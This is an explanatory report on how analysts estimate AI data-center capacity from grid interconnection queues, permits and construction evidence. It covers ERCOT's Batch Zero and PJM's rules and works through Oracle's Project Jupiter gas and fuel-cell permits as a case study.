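# Tracking AI data-center construction through filings, permits and physical evidence

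## What counts as data-center capacity

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of several buildings, full of specialized chips for training and running artificial-intelligence (AI) models. Companies describe these sites by how much electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), because the power supply limits how many chips can run there. In November 2026, the public database kept by Epoch AI, a research organization, listed 96 such sites. Together they could deliver 15.1 GW to their computers and draw 19.6 GW in total. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW.

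Announced capacity is far larger than this. Sightline Climate (2026), a market-intelligence firm, tracks 190 GW of projects that companies have announced since 2024. The two totals differ in scope, since Sightline includes every kind of data center above 50 MW, and Epoch estimates that its own list covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Even so, much of the gap consists of unfinished projects, some of which may never be started. To find out which projects are being built, investors, grid planners and researchers use grid applications, permits, equipment orders, satellite images, company accounts and construction statistics. Before they can add up the capacity, they have to decide what a megawatt of "capacity" refers to.

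### The parts of a site and the companies behind it

Inside the halls, servers stand in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's standard AI rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors. There the heat escapes through either cooling towers, which evaporate water, or air-cooled chillers, which are large refrigerators with fans that pull outside air over their coils. Both sit on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them.

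Electricity usually arrives through a substation, a yard of transformers that lowers the voltage of grid power to a level the site can use. Rows of diesel generators take over if the main supply fails; the plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238. Some sites also have behind-the-meter power, which they generate on or beside the premises. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid as it grew.

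Several companies can be involved in one site. In the simplest case, a hyperscaler builds for its own use. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run very large clouds: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and, in most recent counts, Oracle. They also build for others. Amazon owns the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, and Anthropic uses it. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe runs the construction, Epoch lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI uses the computers. A colocation developer builds data centers and rents the space and power to tenants. Core Scientific does this at Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, a neocloud (a younger cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips). OpenAI is one of CoreWeave's customers.

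The same megawatts can appear in announcements by a developer, a neocloud and an AI company, so adding up the three counts one building three times. Ownership is easier to establish than use. Epoch AI records the two in separate columns, and they can differ. For example, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company (xAI in older sources), owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch lists Anthropic as its user. For many sites the contracts are secret, so the user column is a guess.

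### IT power, facility power and energy

IT power is the electrical power available to the servers, the switches that link them and the machines that manage them. Facility power is the most that the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Ordinary PUE divides the energy a facility consumes over some period, usually a year, by the energy its IT equipment consumes in the same period. Peak PUE, the version in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, divides maximum facility power by maximum IT power. Peak PUE should be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

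When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that the ratio of a site's facility power to its IT power is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. A site announced at 1 GW of facility power would then have 833 MW of IT power if it belongs to a hyperscaler, 17% more than the 714 MW it would have otherwise. Only part of the IT power goes to the GPUs. Epoch estimates from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems that all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much power as the servers, and that the servers draw 1.53 times as much as the GPUs inside them.

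| Power at full load, for a 1 GW site | Peak PUE 1.4 | Peak PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole facility | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| All IT equipment | 714 MW | 833 MW |
| Servers | 627 MW | 731 MW |
| GPUs alone | 410 MW | 478 MW |

So less than half of the headline gigawatt reaches the AI chips. The last two rows would be different for a site that uses Google's or Amazon's own processors.

Epoch's ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power is a rough estimate. It averages two published values, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, which surveys data-center operators, and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Uptime value is an ordinary PUE, which is an average over time, but Epoch uses it to estimate a peak. The weighting of sites also strongly affects newer survey results. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average at 1.52,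 or 1.36 when facilities are weighted by size, and new large ones routinely report 1.3 or lower. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Epoch's own totals for its 96 sites imply a ratio of 1.3. Confusing IT gigawatts with facility gigawatts causes an error of roughly a quarter to a third, both in the capacity figure and in any cost per gigawatt calculated from it.

Power and energy are also easy to confuse. Megawatts measure the rate at which a site uses electricity, while megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the total amount it uses. A 1 GW site running at full power uses 1,000 MWh an hour, or 8.76 million MWh a year, which is close to the roughly 9 million MWh that Seattle uses annually. Epoch estimates that average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity, which would bring the site's annual use down to 5.3 to 7.0 million MWh. Permits and announcements use megawatts and most electricity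 statistics use megawatt-hours, so comparing them requires an assumption about the site's average draw.

### From announcement to running chips

Most projects pass through eight stages, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

| Stage | Where outsiders find evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Press releases, earnings calls | Nearly everything |
| Land secured | Property records, rezoning requests, tax agreements | Whether power will be available |
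| Power agreed | Utility contracts, grid operators' lists of large-load requests | When the power arrives |
| Permitted | Air, water and building permits | Whether the owner will build to the full permitted size |
| Equipment ordered | Manufacturers' backlogs, buyers' purchase commitments | Which site the equipment is for |
| Under construction | Satellite images of cleared land, roofs and chillers | Whether building and power will be ready together |
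| Energized | Working substation or turbines, thermal images from drones, company reports of "active" power | How many computers are installed |
| Filled with running chips | Company statements, estimates from chip sales | Who uses them |

The order is logical more than chronological. Developers often order equipment long before they have permits, and they may announce at any point.

Power tends to take longest. "Time to power" is the period from a developer's first connection request to when the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) gives a US average of four years, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022, and credits the property firm JLL. But JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* gives an average of more than four years only for primary markets, the busiest ones. CBRE, another property firm, estimates two to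 four years in core markets, according to Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook*. Waits vary more from place to place than these averages do. Lovely reports seven years for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market.

In the law firm Foley's industry survey, *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), regulation and permitting were the most common point at which projects break down. A single air permit, which allows a site to run polluting equipment such as turbines, can take most of a year. New Mexico's environment department received the applications for the gas turbines at a planned Oracle campus in November 2025 and aimed to decide by April 2026, but then moved the date to July (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, 2026). Once it has its permits, a large site typically needs more than a year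 before it is energized, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026).

The average lead time for data-center equipment worldwide is 33 weeks, 50% longer than before 2020, according to JLL figures reported by the trade publication Facilities Management Advisor. Large power transformers have lead times of two to four years. Developers place orders up to 24 months ahead, but more than half of projects in 2025 ran at least three months late.

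Published estimates of construction time disagree. Sightline gives 12 to 18 months as typical, while Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone. Some of the difference comes from using different start and end points. Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing to the first sign of live electrical load. Without direct evidence of load, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for interior work, racks and networking, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, on this measure, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), reaching 1 GW of facility power took, or was expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection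 for its Colossus 2.

Construction can fall behind such projections even when they are based on permits and images. In November 2025 Epoch expected Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio to pass 1 GW of facility power the following May. A year later Prometheus was not among the five largest sites on Epoch's list, and the fifth-largest had only 473 MW of IT power.

Builders are nonetheless getting faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, covers 138 US projects due in 2025 and finds the median build five months shorter than older planning models assume. This is compatible with JLL's count of delays, which measures projects against their own schedules. SynMax's figure covers only projects that break ground, so it leaves out the years some developers spend waiting for a grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues say delivery can take more than four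 years from the purchase of the land.

The last two stages are easy to confuse. Lovely warns contractors that a finished building can lack power. A site can also have power but few computers. Companies define "operational" differently. Epoch notes that some count a site as operational from its first power draw and others from the day its computing clusters come online.

### Why announcements alone mislead

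The most common fault in totals of announced capacity is that they mix projects at different stages. Early in 2026 Sightline counted at least 16 GW due to open that year, across about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW or so had only been announced. Developers had not disclosed how they would get power for a quarter of the projects. With a build time of 12 to 18 months, almost none of the 11 GW could open on time, which would make more than two-thirds of the total late. Yet Sightline forecast that only 30–50% would be late. Either it expected some very quick builds or it suspected that more was under construction than its records showed. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset, argue that more was under construction. They say that the two biggest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the US.

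SynMax's figures support the same conclusion about announcements, though not about the amount under construction. Nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW initially claimed they would open in 2026. By April, SynMax considered about 200 of them, totaling about 10 GW, likely to do so.

CoreWeave (2026) separately reported over 1.7 GW of "active" power and over 4.6 GW of "contracted" power at the end of September. A headline with only the contracted figure would make the company's active power look nearly three times as large as it was.

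Some estimates also confuse a campus's final size with its first phase. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025, with the first 50 MW due in the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that counted the full 1.2 GW as 2026 capacity, 24 times what the company had promised for that year. The 50 MW phase was also late: the builders broke ground in November 2025 and had not started the shell when the SemiAnalysis article appeared in June 2026. First phases slip at experienced companies' sites too, but newcomers' schedules are the least reliable. At the New Jersey campus of Nebius, another neocloud, the developer had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but mid-December images showed cooling equipment for only about 25 MW.

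A site described as "1 GW" may have 1 GW of facility power or 1 GW of IT power. Chip counts are also ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so an order for 50,000 "GB200s" may mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Some announced megawatts are not data-center capacity. Microsoft's plans for its site at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, include a 250 MW solar project that will not supply the data center, but will match some of its gas-fired electricity with carbon-free power elsewhere.

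Converting IT power to facility power sometimes resolves an apparent shortfall. Crusoe planned to bring the Abilene campus to 1.2 GW about two years after construction began. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the campus at 824 MW of IT power, about two-thirds of the planned figure. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that corresponds to about 1.15 GW for the whole facility, within 5% of Crusoe's plan.

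## Requests to connect data centers to the grid

Because power tends to take longest to secure, developers apply for it early, sometimes before they have a tenant. They file a large-load request, which asks a utility or grid operator to connect a big new consumer of electricity or to supply more to an existing one. Texas defines a large load as 75 MW or more. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, has proposed a threshold of 50 MW.

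Grid operators keep these requests in a large-load queue, separate from the queue for power plants and batteries that would supply the grid. The two are easy to confuse in Texas because their totals happen to be similar. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, counted 1,949 requests from generators totaling 463 GW in its operational overview for June (ERCOT, 2026). Solar farms and batteries made up over 70% of that capacity. By August the large-load queue held about 474 GW of proposed demand.

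### What an applicant files and pays

In Texas, a developer applies through the local transmission utility, which submits the project to ERCOT. Senate Bill 6, a state law signed in 2025, requires the developer to show that it controls the site and pay a study fee of at least $100,000, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The developer must also pay for most of the grid upgrades it needs, agree to be cut off in an emergency and disclose any duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, as Kern (2026) explains in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project*. Utilities apply the law through checklists. AEP Texas, for example, asks for proof of financing, upfront money for construction and a statement of where the electricity will come from, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

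In the studies that follow, engineers model the grid with the new load attached, check whether lines would overload or voltage would become unstable, and work out which upgrades would prevent these problems. They also need a model of how the data center's own equipment responds to a disturbance, because many sites disconnect themselves when the voltage dips. In June, ERCOT reported that four groups of large loads could together drop more than 3.2 GW this way.

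Texas used to study projects one at a time, but each new project can change the results for its neighbors, so engineers had to repeat the work. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new process in which ERCOT studies many projects together and divides the available capacity among them. The first group is called Batch Zero.

The developer does not commit to build, and the utility does not commit to deliver power, until they sign an interconnection agreement or a contract for service. Texas has yet to settle its standard terms. A draft that the commission's staff released for comment in November would require the customer to pay the full cost of its own connection, make nonrefundable payments toward transmission equipment and owe a minimum bill tied to its contracted peak, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT could also reassign a customer's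 capacity in certain cases.

Pennsylvania, part of PJM's region, has published a model tariff for large customers that its utilities can adapt. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) describes a contract of at least five years that starts after a ramp-up period of three to five years. The customer owes minimum charges throughout, even if it cuts its use or leaves. Signing such a contract is much stronger evidence that a developer intends to build than applying for a connection.

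### One project, four requests

A developer can withdraw cheaply before signing an agreement. The minimum fee in Texas is $100,000, or $200 per megawatt for a 500 MW project. For comparison, $100,000 is less than 0.001% of the cost of Cloudburst's San Marcos campus, a project of more than $10 billion.

Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data center. Because waits for power vary so much, it asks utilities in Texas, Ohio, Virginia and Georgia how soon they could supply it. Each utility records 500 MW, so the four queues show 2 GW of new demand for a building that will draw 500 MW at most. The company will drop three of the requests once it chooses a site, but until then those three utilities may be planning power lines for a customer they will never have. A national electricity forecast that adds up the four queues will overstate the company's demand by 1.5 GW.

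The Texas disclosure rule would catch a company that applied to four Texas utilities, but it would not catch this case, because only one of the four requests is in Texas. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, which summarizes reporting by Latitude Media, attributes many of the Texas requests to hyperscalers comparing several sites.

Other requests have no committed user. Someone who controls land can apply for power and then look for a company to build there, because a site with a place in the queue is easier to sell. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe landowners and developers who announce projects on preliminary power estimates, without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas and scheduled the first phase for early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer, partners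 and customers. A year later there had been no further news.

Phased campuses inflate the total too, because ERCOT adds up what applicants want by 2033, however small the first phase.

### How a utility discounts its queue

Planners give less weight to projects at earlier stages, because building for every request would mean building far too much. In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) split its queue, then 445.8 GW, into five stages. The table applies an illustrative weight to each stage, though ERCOT itself uses no such scale.

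| Stage | Requested | Illustrative weight | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 2% | 6.4 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 15% | 14.1 GW |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 50% | 11.0 GW |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 90% | 2.9 GW |
| Energized | 5.9 GW | 100% | 5.9 GW |
| Total | 445.8 GW | | 40.3 GW |

The total depends heavily on the first weight, which is also the hardest to estimate. If 10% of the projects without studies went ahead, the total would be 65.9 GW.

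The same weights reduce the megawatts counted for the duplicated project. If its request in one state has met the study requirements, a second is under review and the other two have no studies, the four utilities count a total of 250 + 75 + 10 + 10 = 345 MW. But either one of them will have to supply 500 MW or none will. Weights like these can give a reasonable total for hundreds of projects, but they are wrong for almost any single one, so a utility with only a few large applicants cannot rely on them.

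Ideally planners would base the weights on experience. ERCOT considered a "realization rate", based on whether computing loads that were due to connect in earlier years had done so, but decided instead to plan transmission around the projects that qualify for Batch Zero. AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that comply with Senate Bill 6, 88% of them for data centers and cryptocurrency miners. That is nearly twice what ERCOT listed statewide as having met its study requirements in April. AEP cautions that the timing depends on the availability of resources, so even contracted loads can connect late.

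Sites approved to draw power may not use all of it. By June, ERCOT had approved 8,926 MW of large loads to energize, and their individual peaks that month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44%. Those peaks may have occurred at different times, so the most the sites drew at any one moment was probably lower. Some of the gap is normal, because a site may take months or years to fill with computers.

### The Texas queue

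ERCOT had just under 72 GW of large-load requests under study in late 2024 and over 200 GW eleven months later, including 80 projects of more than 1 GW each, according to Henry, in *Large Load Update*. ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) gave a total of about 410 GW on March 26, up 178 GW since the end of 2025, with data centers making up about 87%. Texas's record peak demand at the time was 85.5 GW, set in August 2023, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

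The latest public figure, from August, is just over 474 GW across more than 1,800 requests, about 90% of them for data centers. The grid's record peak demand has since risen to a little over 90 GW, so the queue is still about five times as large.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings began to slow once Senate Bill 6 took effect, but the queue totals give little support for this. The queue dipped slightly in February and early March, when some developers canceled, and again between April and June. However, the increase of 178 GW came in the first quarter of 2026, well after the governor had signed the law. ERCOT received 198 new requests that quarter, and some developers may have hurried to apply before its planned switch to batch studies. The total also combines new filings, cancellations and changes in size, so it could keep growing while speculation declined. The claim can't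 be tested fairly until the standard agreement is in force.

ERCOT's Batch Zero has done more to separate serious projects from the rest. Developers had until July 10 to submit studies and other data, and on September 3 ERCOT sent utilities its provisional classification.

| Class | Projects | Capacity | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | Energized or far advanced; ERCOT takes the capacity as given |
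| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | May receive all, part or none of its request for now |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | Must wait for a later batch |

Base-load projects average about 325 MW and the others about 810 MW, so larger requests tend to be less advanced. The three classes total 496.5 GW, more than the 474 GW in the August queue. The two counts must differ in scope or date, so 66.4 GW can't be treated as a share of 474 GW.

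The top class alone is over seven times what ERCOT had approved to energize by June, and more than three times the 19.6 GW that all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw. The classification is conditional, so a project can still lose its place if it fails verification or does not correct its technical data, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). ERCOT expects to finish the transmission plan for the batch in fall 2027.

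### The pause of August 2026

The classification came almost four weeks late because Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission on August 3 to audit the projects in the queue, amid growing local opposition to data centers. ERCOT halted Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to energize. On August 20 the commission let the classification continue on a later schedule, though the stop on new connections remained.

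A second pause followed on September 21, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT had finished. The governor's office notified the agency on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. As of November 28, the National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had resumed connections, although some news coverage took the end of the permit pause to mean that Texas had cleared all 1,800 projects to proceed.

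By December 3, 95% of the projects covered by the audit had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present the findings to the commission a week later. The next steps are uncertain because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centers when she takes office on January 19.

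The audit included more than 250 questions, and the answers could have let outsiders check the queue project by project. But ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential. When it later asked developers for permission to publish them, the developers of only six projects had agreed by December 3. ERCOT has since offered to give each site's county instead of its coordinates. Regulators will not name the projects whose developers refuse, so outsiders will mostly see totals.

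### PJM and the federal rules

Texas can rewrite its rules quickly because its grid lies almost entirely within the state. PJM covers all or part of 13 states, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees its transmission service, while the states control retail service. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation, because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

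PJM submitted a new plan on November 16 to study large loads and new power plants together in a single 12-month process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM lists "speculative requests" among the problems it wants to solve. It would also keep a registry of loads of 50 MW or more and study any increase in their service. The registry could make duplicate requests within the region easier to spot, but it would not help identify a second application in Texas. PJM expects to take the first applications under the new process in late November 2027.

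PJM's headline number is much smaller than ERCOT's because it is a forecast, while ERCOT's 474 GW is what developers have requested. PJM's 2025 forecast has peak demand rising by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that. Comparing the 30 GW with ERCOT's 474 GW is therefore of little use for understanding how the two regions differ.

No uniform federal rule exists yet. On June 18 FERC ordered PJM and five other regional operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. It asked for clearer applications and studies, protection of other customers from upgrade costs, and rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The order did not cover ERCOT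 because FERC has little authority over the Texas grid.

All six grid operators have now filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals share some tools, such as deposits and proof of readiness, but differ on costs, on when an operator may cut supply and on whether a project must bring its own power. Anyone comparing queues will therefore still have to check the entry requirements for each one.

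### How much of the demand is phantom

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most of this demand will never appear. They put US queues at more than 1,000 GW, twice the level they reported in December 2025, and call the vast majority highly speculative. They estimate that 311 GW of the roughly 410 GW in the Texas queue in April was phantom. Kern reports similar doubts among officials. In April Pablo Vegas, who runs ERCOT, said he expected less growth than the forecast showed. In June Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas commission, said he doubted that much of the projected load would ever reach the state.

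The 311 GW figure is much less well supported than the argument. It comes from a firm that sells its own forecast of which data centers will be built, and the firm states it in one sentence without giving a method. ERCOT's data offer some indirect support, since 321 GW had no studies in April and ERCOT excluded 302 GW from Batch Zero in September. But neither category consists only of phantom projects. Some of the excluded projects may be new. The "no studies" category also includes megawatts that ERCOT reviewed but did not approve, which stay there until someone finds a way to connect them. The customers behind them may be serious, and the grid may be too weak to serve them.

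Three of the four requests in the earlier example are duplicates, so they are phantom from the utilities' point of view, but the company does want 500 MW. Removing the duplicates corrects the forecast for each place without showing that the company wants less computing.

The 99 GW outside the phantom total (410 GW minus 311 GW) is also unlikely to be built in full, since it is more than Texas has ever used at once. For grid-connected sites, the smaller counts from later stages are a better guide to what is being built.

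The queue also misses some real projects, because ERCOT's process generally does not cover sites with no grid connection. Some developers are choosing to build such sites. Chevron, for example, plans a gas plant for Microsoft that would run separately from the grid. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* counts about 26 GW of permitted on-site gas generation at Texas data centers. Some of those sites will also use the grid, so adding the 26 GW to the queue would count them twice. For sites that stay off the grid, generator permits are among the few official records of planned power use.

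## Permits and other local filings

Nearly every US site, whether or not it uses the grid, needs approval from local and state bodies before its builders can clear land, put up buildings, draw water or run engines. The applications are often public, and they are more specific than press releases because the developer has to describe a particular site. Epoch AI counts permits among the most reliable sources on future plans but warns that the plans sometimes change.

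### What each filing can reveal

| Filing | Who receives it | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or land-use case | City or county | Address, acreage, landowner, number of buildings at full size |
| Building permit | City or county | Blueprints, floor area, which building comes first |
| Water permit | Local utility or state | Type of cooling, planned water flow |
| Air permit | State or regional air agency | Number, type and size of generators and turbines |
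| Tax abatement agreement | County or city | Promised investment, deadlines, the company that gets the tax break |
| Gas pipeline application | State regulator or FERC | Daily gas volume, route, customer, planned start date |

Developers often file under an unfamiliar company name, so the first job is to find out who is behind it. Project Jupiter, a campus that STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico, has appeared under several names. The first applications for its power plants came from Acoma LLC. *The Santa Teresa Data Center*, published by the local news site El Chuqueño, reported that Acoma had the same street address as BorderPlex Digital Assets, the campus's original promoter. A later application came from Yucca Growth Infrastructure. The state's notices for Acoma and Yucca list the same office suite in Austin and the same coordinates, 3.6 miles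 south of Santa Teresa, so the two names can be linked without confirmation from the companies.

The owner named on a form may not control the property. Acoma named Doña Ana County as the owner of the power plants, while Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) describes Oracle as the campus's tenant. The county approved $165 billion in bonds for the project in 2025. In such bond deals, a local government often holds formal title for tax reasons, while the company pays for the property and controls it.

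### From an air permit to megawatts

Data centers normally need an air permit for their diesel backup generators and any gas turbines. An analyst can estimate facility power by counting the generators, leaving out spares that cover for units under repair, and multiplying by the rating of each. Dividing the result by peak PUE gives an estimate of IT power.

Acoma planned two gas plants at Project Jupiter. Its application for one of them, the "West Microgrid", lists 34 turbines, a mix of two models from GE and Mitsubishi, as quoted by Knuhtsen and colleagues. The example below uses this application and assumes that each turbine produces 30 MW, a round figure for machines of this class, and that four are spares.

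| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the ratings | 34 × 30 MW | 1,020 MW |
| Subtract the spares | 4 × 30 MW | 900 MW |
| Convert to IT power | ÷ 1.4, or ÷ 1.2 | 643 MW, or 750 MW |

With no spares, the last row would be 729 to 850 MW, so the estimate ranges from 643 to 850 MW depending on two numbers that an analyst often has to guess. The rating was also provisional, because Acoma's choice between the two models depended on which it could buy. The estimate leaves out the two diesel emergency generators listed in the state's notice because they would run only when the main plant could not.

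Counting machines is of little use without knowing their sizes. The two plants were to have 41 turbines in total, according to Source NM's *Data center Project Jupiter’s greenhouse gas emissions could rival NM’s largest cities* (2025). Subtracting the West Microgrid's 34 leaves seven for the East Microgrid, but the East's potential emissions were higher, so its turbines were probably much larger.

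Estimating a site's power capacity from its diesel generators depends on the operator wanting to keep the whole site running through a blackout. Many do, but Epoch has found that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. Project Jupiter is an extreme case. Oracle (2026) announced that fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, would replace both the site's turbines and its diesel generators. A count of diesel generators would now put the site's capacity near zero, although Oracle plans up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

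On-site power equipment can also exceed what the computers need. An Oracle executive said the company expected to have surplus power and was exploring ways to share it with the regional grid, according to KUNC's *Oracle revises plans for massive Project Jupiter data center to reduce emissions* (2026), so the 2.45 GW is better treated as a ceiling on the campus's demand.

Because of these problems, Epoch compares permits with other evidence where it can. For the Abilene campus, company reports and Epoch's own models of chips and cooling equipment gave estimates of facility power ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

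### Project Jupiter's two gas plants

A plant in New Mexico that can emit at least 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, generally counts as a major source. Its developer needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit, which requires a much more demanding review. A developer whose equipment could exceed that amount can avoid that review by accepting a binding cap below 250 tons a year.

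Acoma asked for two such caps in November 2025, 248.90 tons for the East Microgrid and 249.97 tons for the West. They total just under 499 tons, about twice the limit for a single plant. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, accused the developers of splitting one project in two to avoid monitoring its effect on the air.

The New Mexico Environment Department ruled both applications incomplete on December 17. Acoma's figures showed that the East plant could emit up to 521 tons a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the West plant could emit up to 388 tons and that the state considered both caps too close to the limit to enforce. The department told Acoma to propose lower caps or apply for major-source permits. Acoma cut the figure for the West plant to 245 tons, and the department accepted both applications as complete in January.

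The caps also affect power estimates. The original caps would have required the East plant to emit 52% less than its potential and the West plant 36% less. Unless Acoma could clean the exhaust further, it would have had to run the turbines well below full output for much of the year. Multiplying their total rating by the 8,760 hours in a year would then greatly overstate the electricity they could supply.

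In March the department postponed its decision, citing about 7,155 comments, and ordered a public hearing. On April 27 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications, and Yucca applied to build a single fuel-cell plant instead. The plant's estimated nitrogen oxide emissions were 37.2 tons a year, according to New Mexico Environment Department (2026). KUNC reported that the new application listed the site as a "minor source", while the state's notice listed it as a "major source". Both labels can be correct, because the first refers to the 250-ton limit for construction permits and the second to Title V, the federal program for operating permits, which has lower thresholds.

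Like a grid request, the application was cheap, with a state fee of $16,170. The construction work is much better evidence of commitment than the application. When Oracle and STACK gave reporters a tour in October, more than 4,000 people were working on the site and the data-center buildings were nearly complete, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). But the buildings had no power. State rules forbid work on the fuel-cell plant until it has a permit, and its site was empty except for a truck carrying a sample of the roughly 7,000 fuel cells the campus needs.

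### The pipeline and the two completion dates

The fuel cells run on gas, and no pipeline yet supplies the campus. In January 2026 Transwestern Pipeline applied to FERC, through an expedited procedure, to build a 17.8-mile line. It would deliver up to 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units, or Btu) to Green Chile Ventures for power generation at a new AI campus. Transwestern's contract called for the line to be in service by August 15, 2026.

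Transwestern's attempt at expedited approval failed within months. In March the state's land office refused to let the line cross state land, and in July it refused a second request. FERC staff objected in April because Transwestern had not shown that New Mexico's historic preservation office had cleared the project. Transwestern missed the May 13 deadline for supplying that proof, so FERC turned the expedited request into a full case under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) scheduled the assessment for completion by September 4 and gave other agencies until December 3 to rule on any federal permits they handle.

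FERC's staff concluded that the New Mexico pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. The 12 states in the coalition want FERC to approve the pipeline quickly, but New Mexico's attorney general told FERC on October 5 that its review was inadequate.

The pipeline's capacity is a check on the plans for the power plant. Gas arriving at 400,000 dekatherms a day carries energy at a rate of about 4.9 GW, so the fuel cells would have to turn half of it into electricity to produce 2.45 GW. The turbine applications allowed for more than 14 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Using a dekatherm (a million Btu) of natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide, so emitting that much would take about 655,000 dekatherms a day, over 60% more than the pipeline could carry. The campus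 would have needed a second source of gas to reach the output used to calculate the emissions figure.

In October Oracle said its latest redesign would cut the plant's greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 million tons a year to 5.7 million, according to Source NM's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). By the same arithmetic, the old figure is close to what the plant would emit if it burned all the gas the pipeline could carry in a year, and the new one is about two-thirds of that. Unless better efficiency or carbon capture explains some of the reduction, the campus will use about a third less gas and produce correspondingly less electricity.

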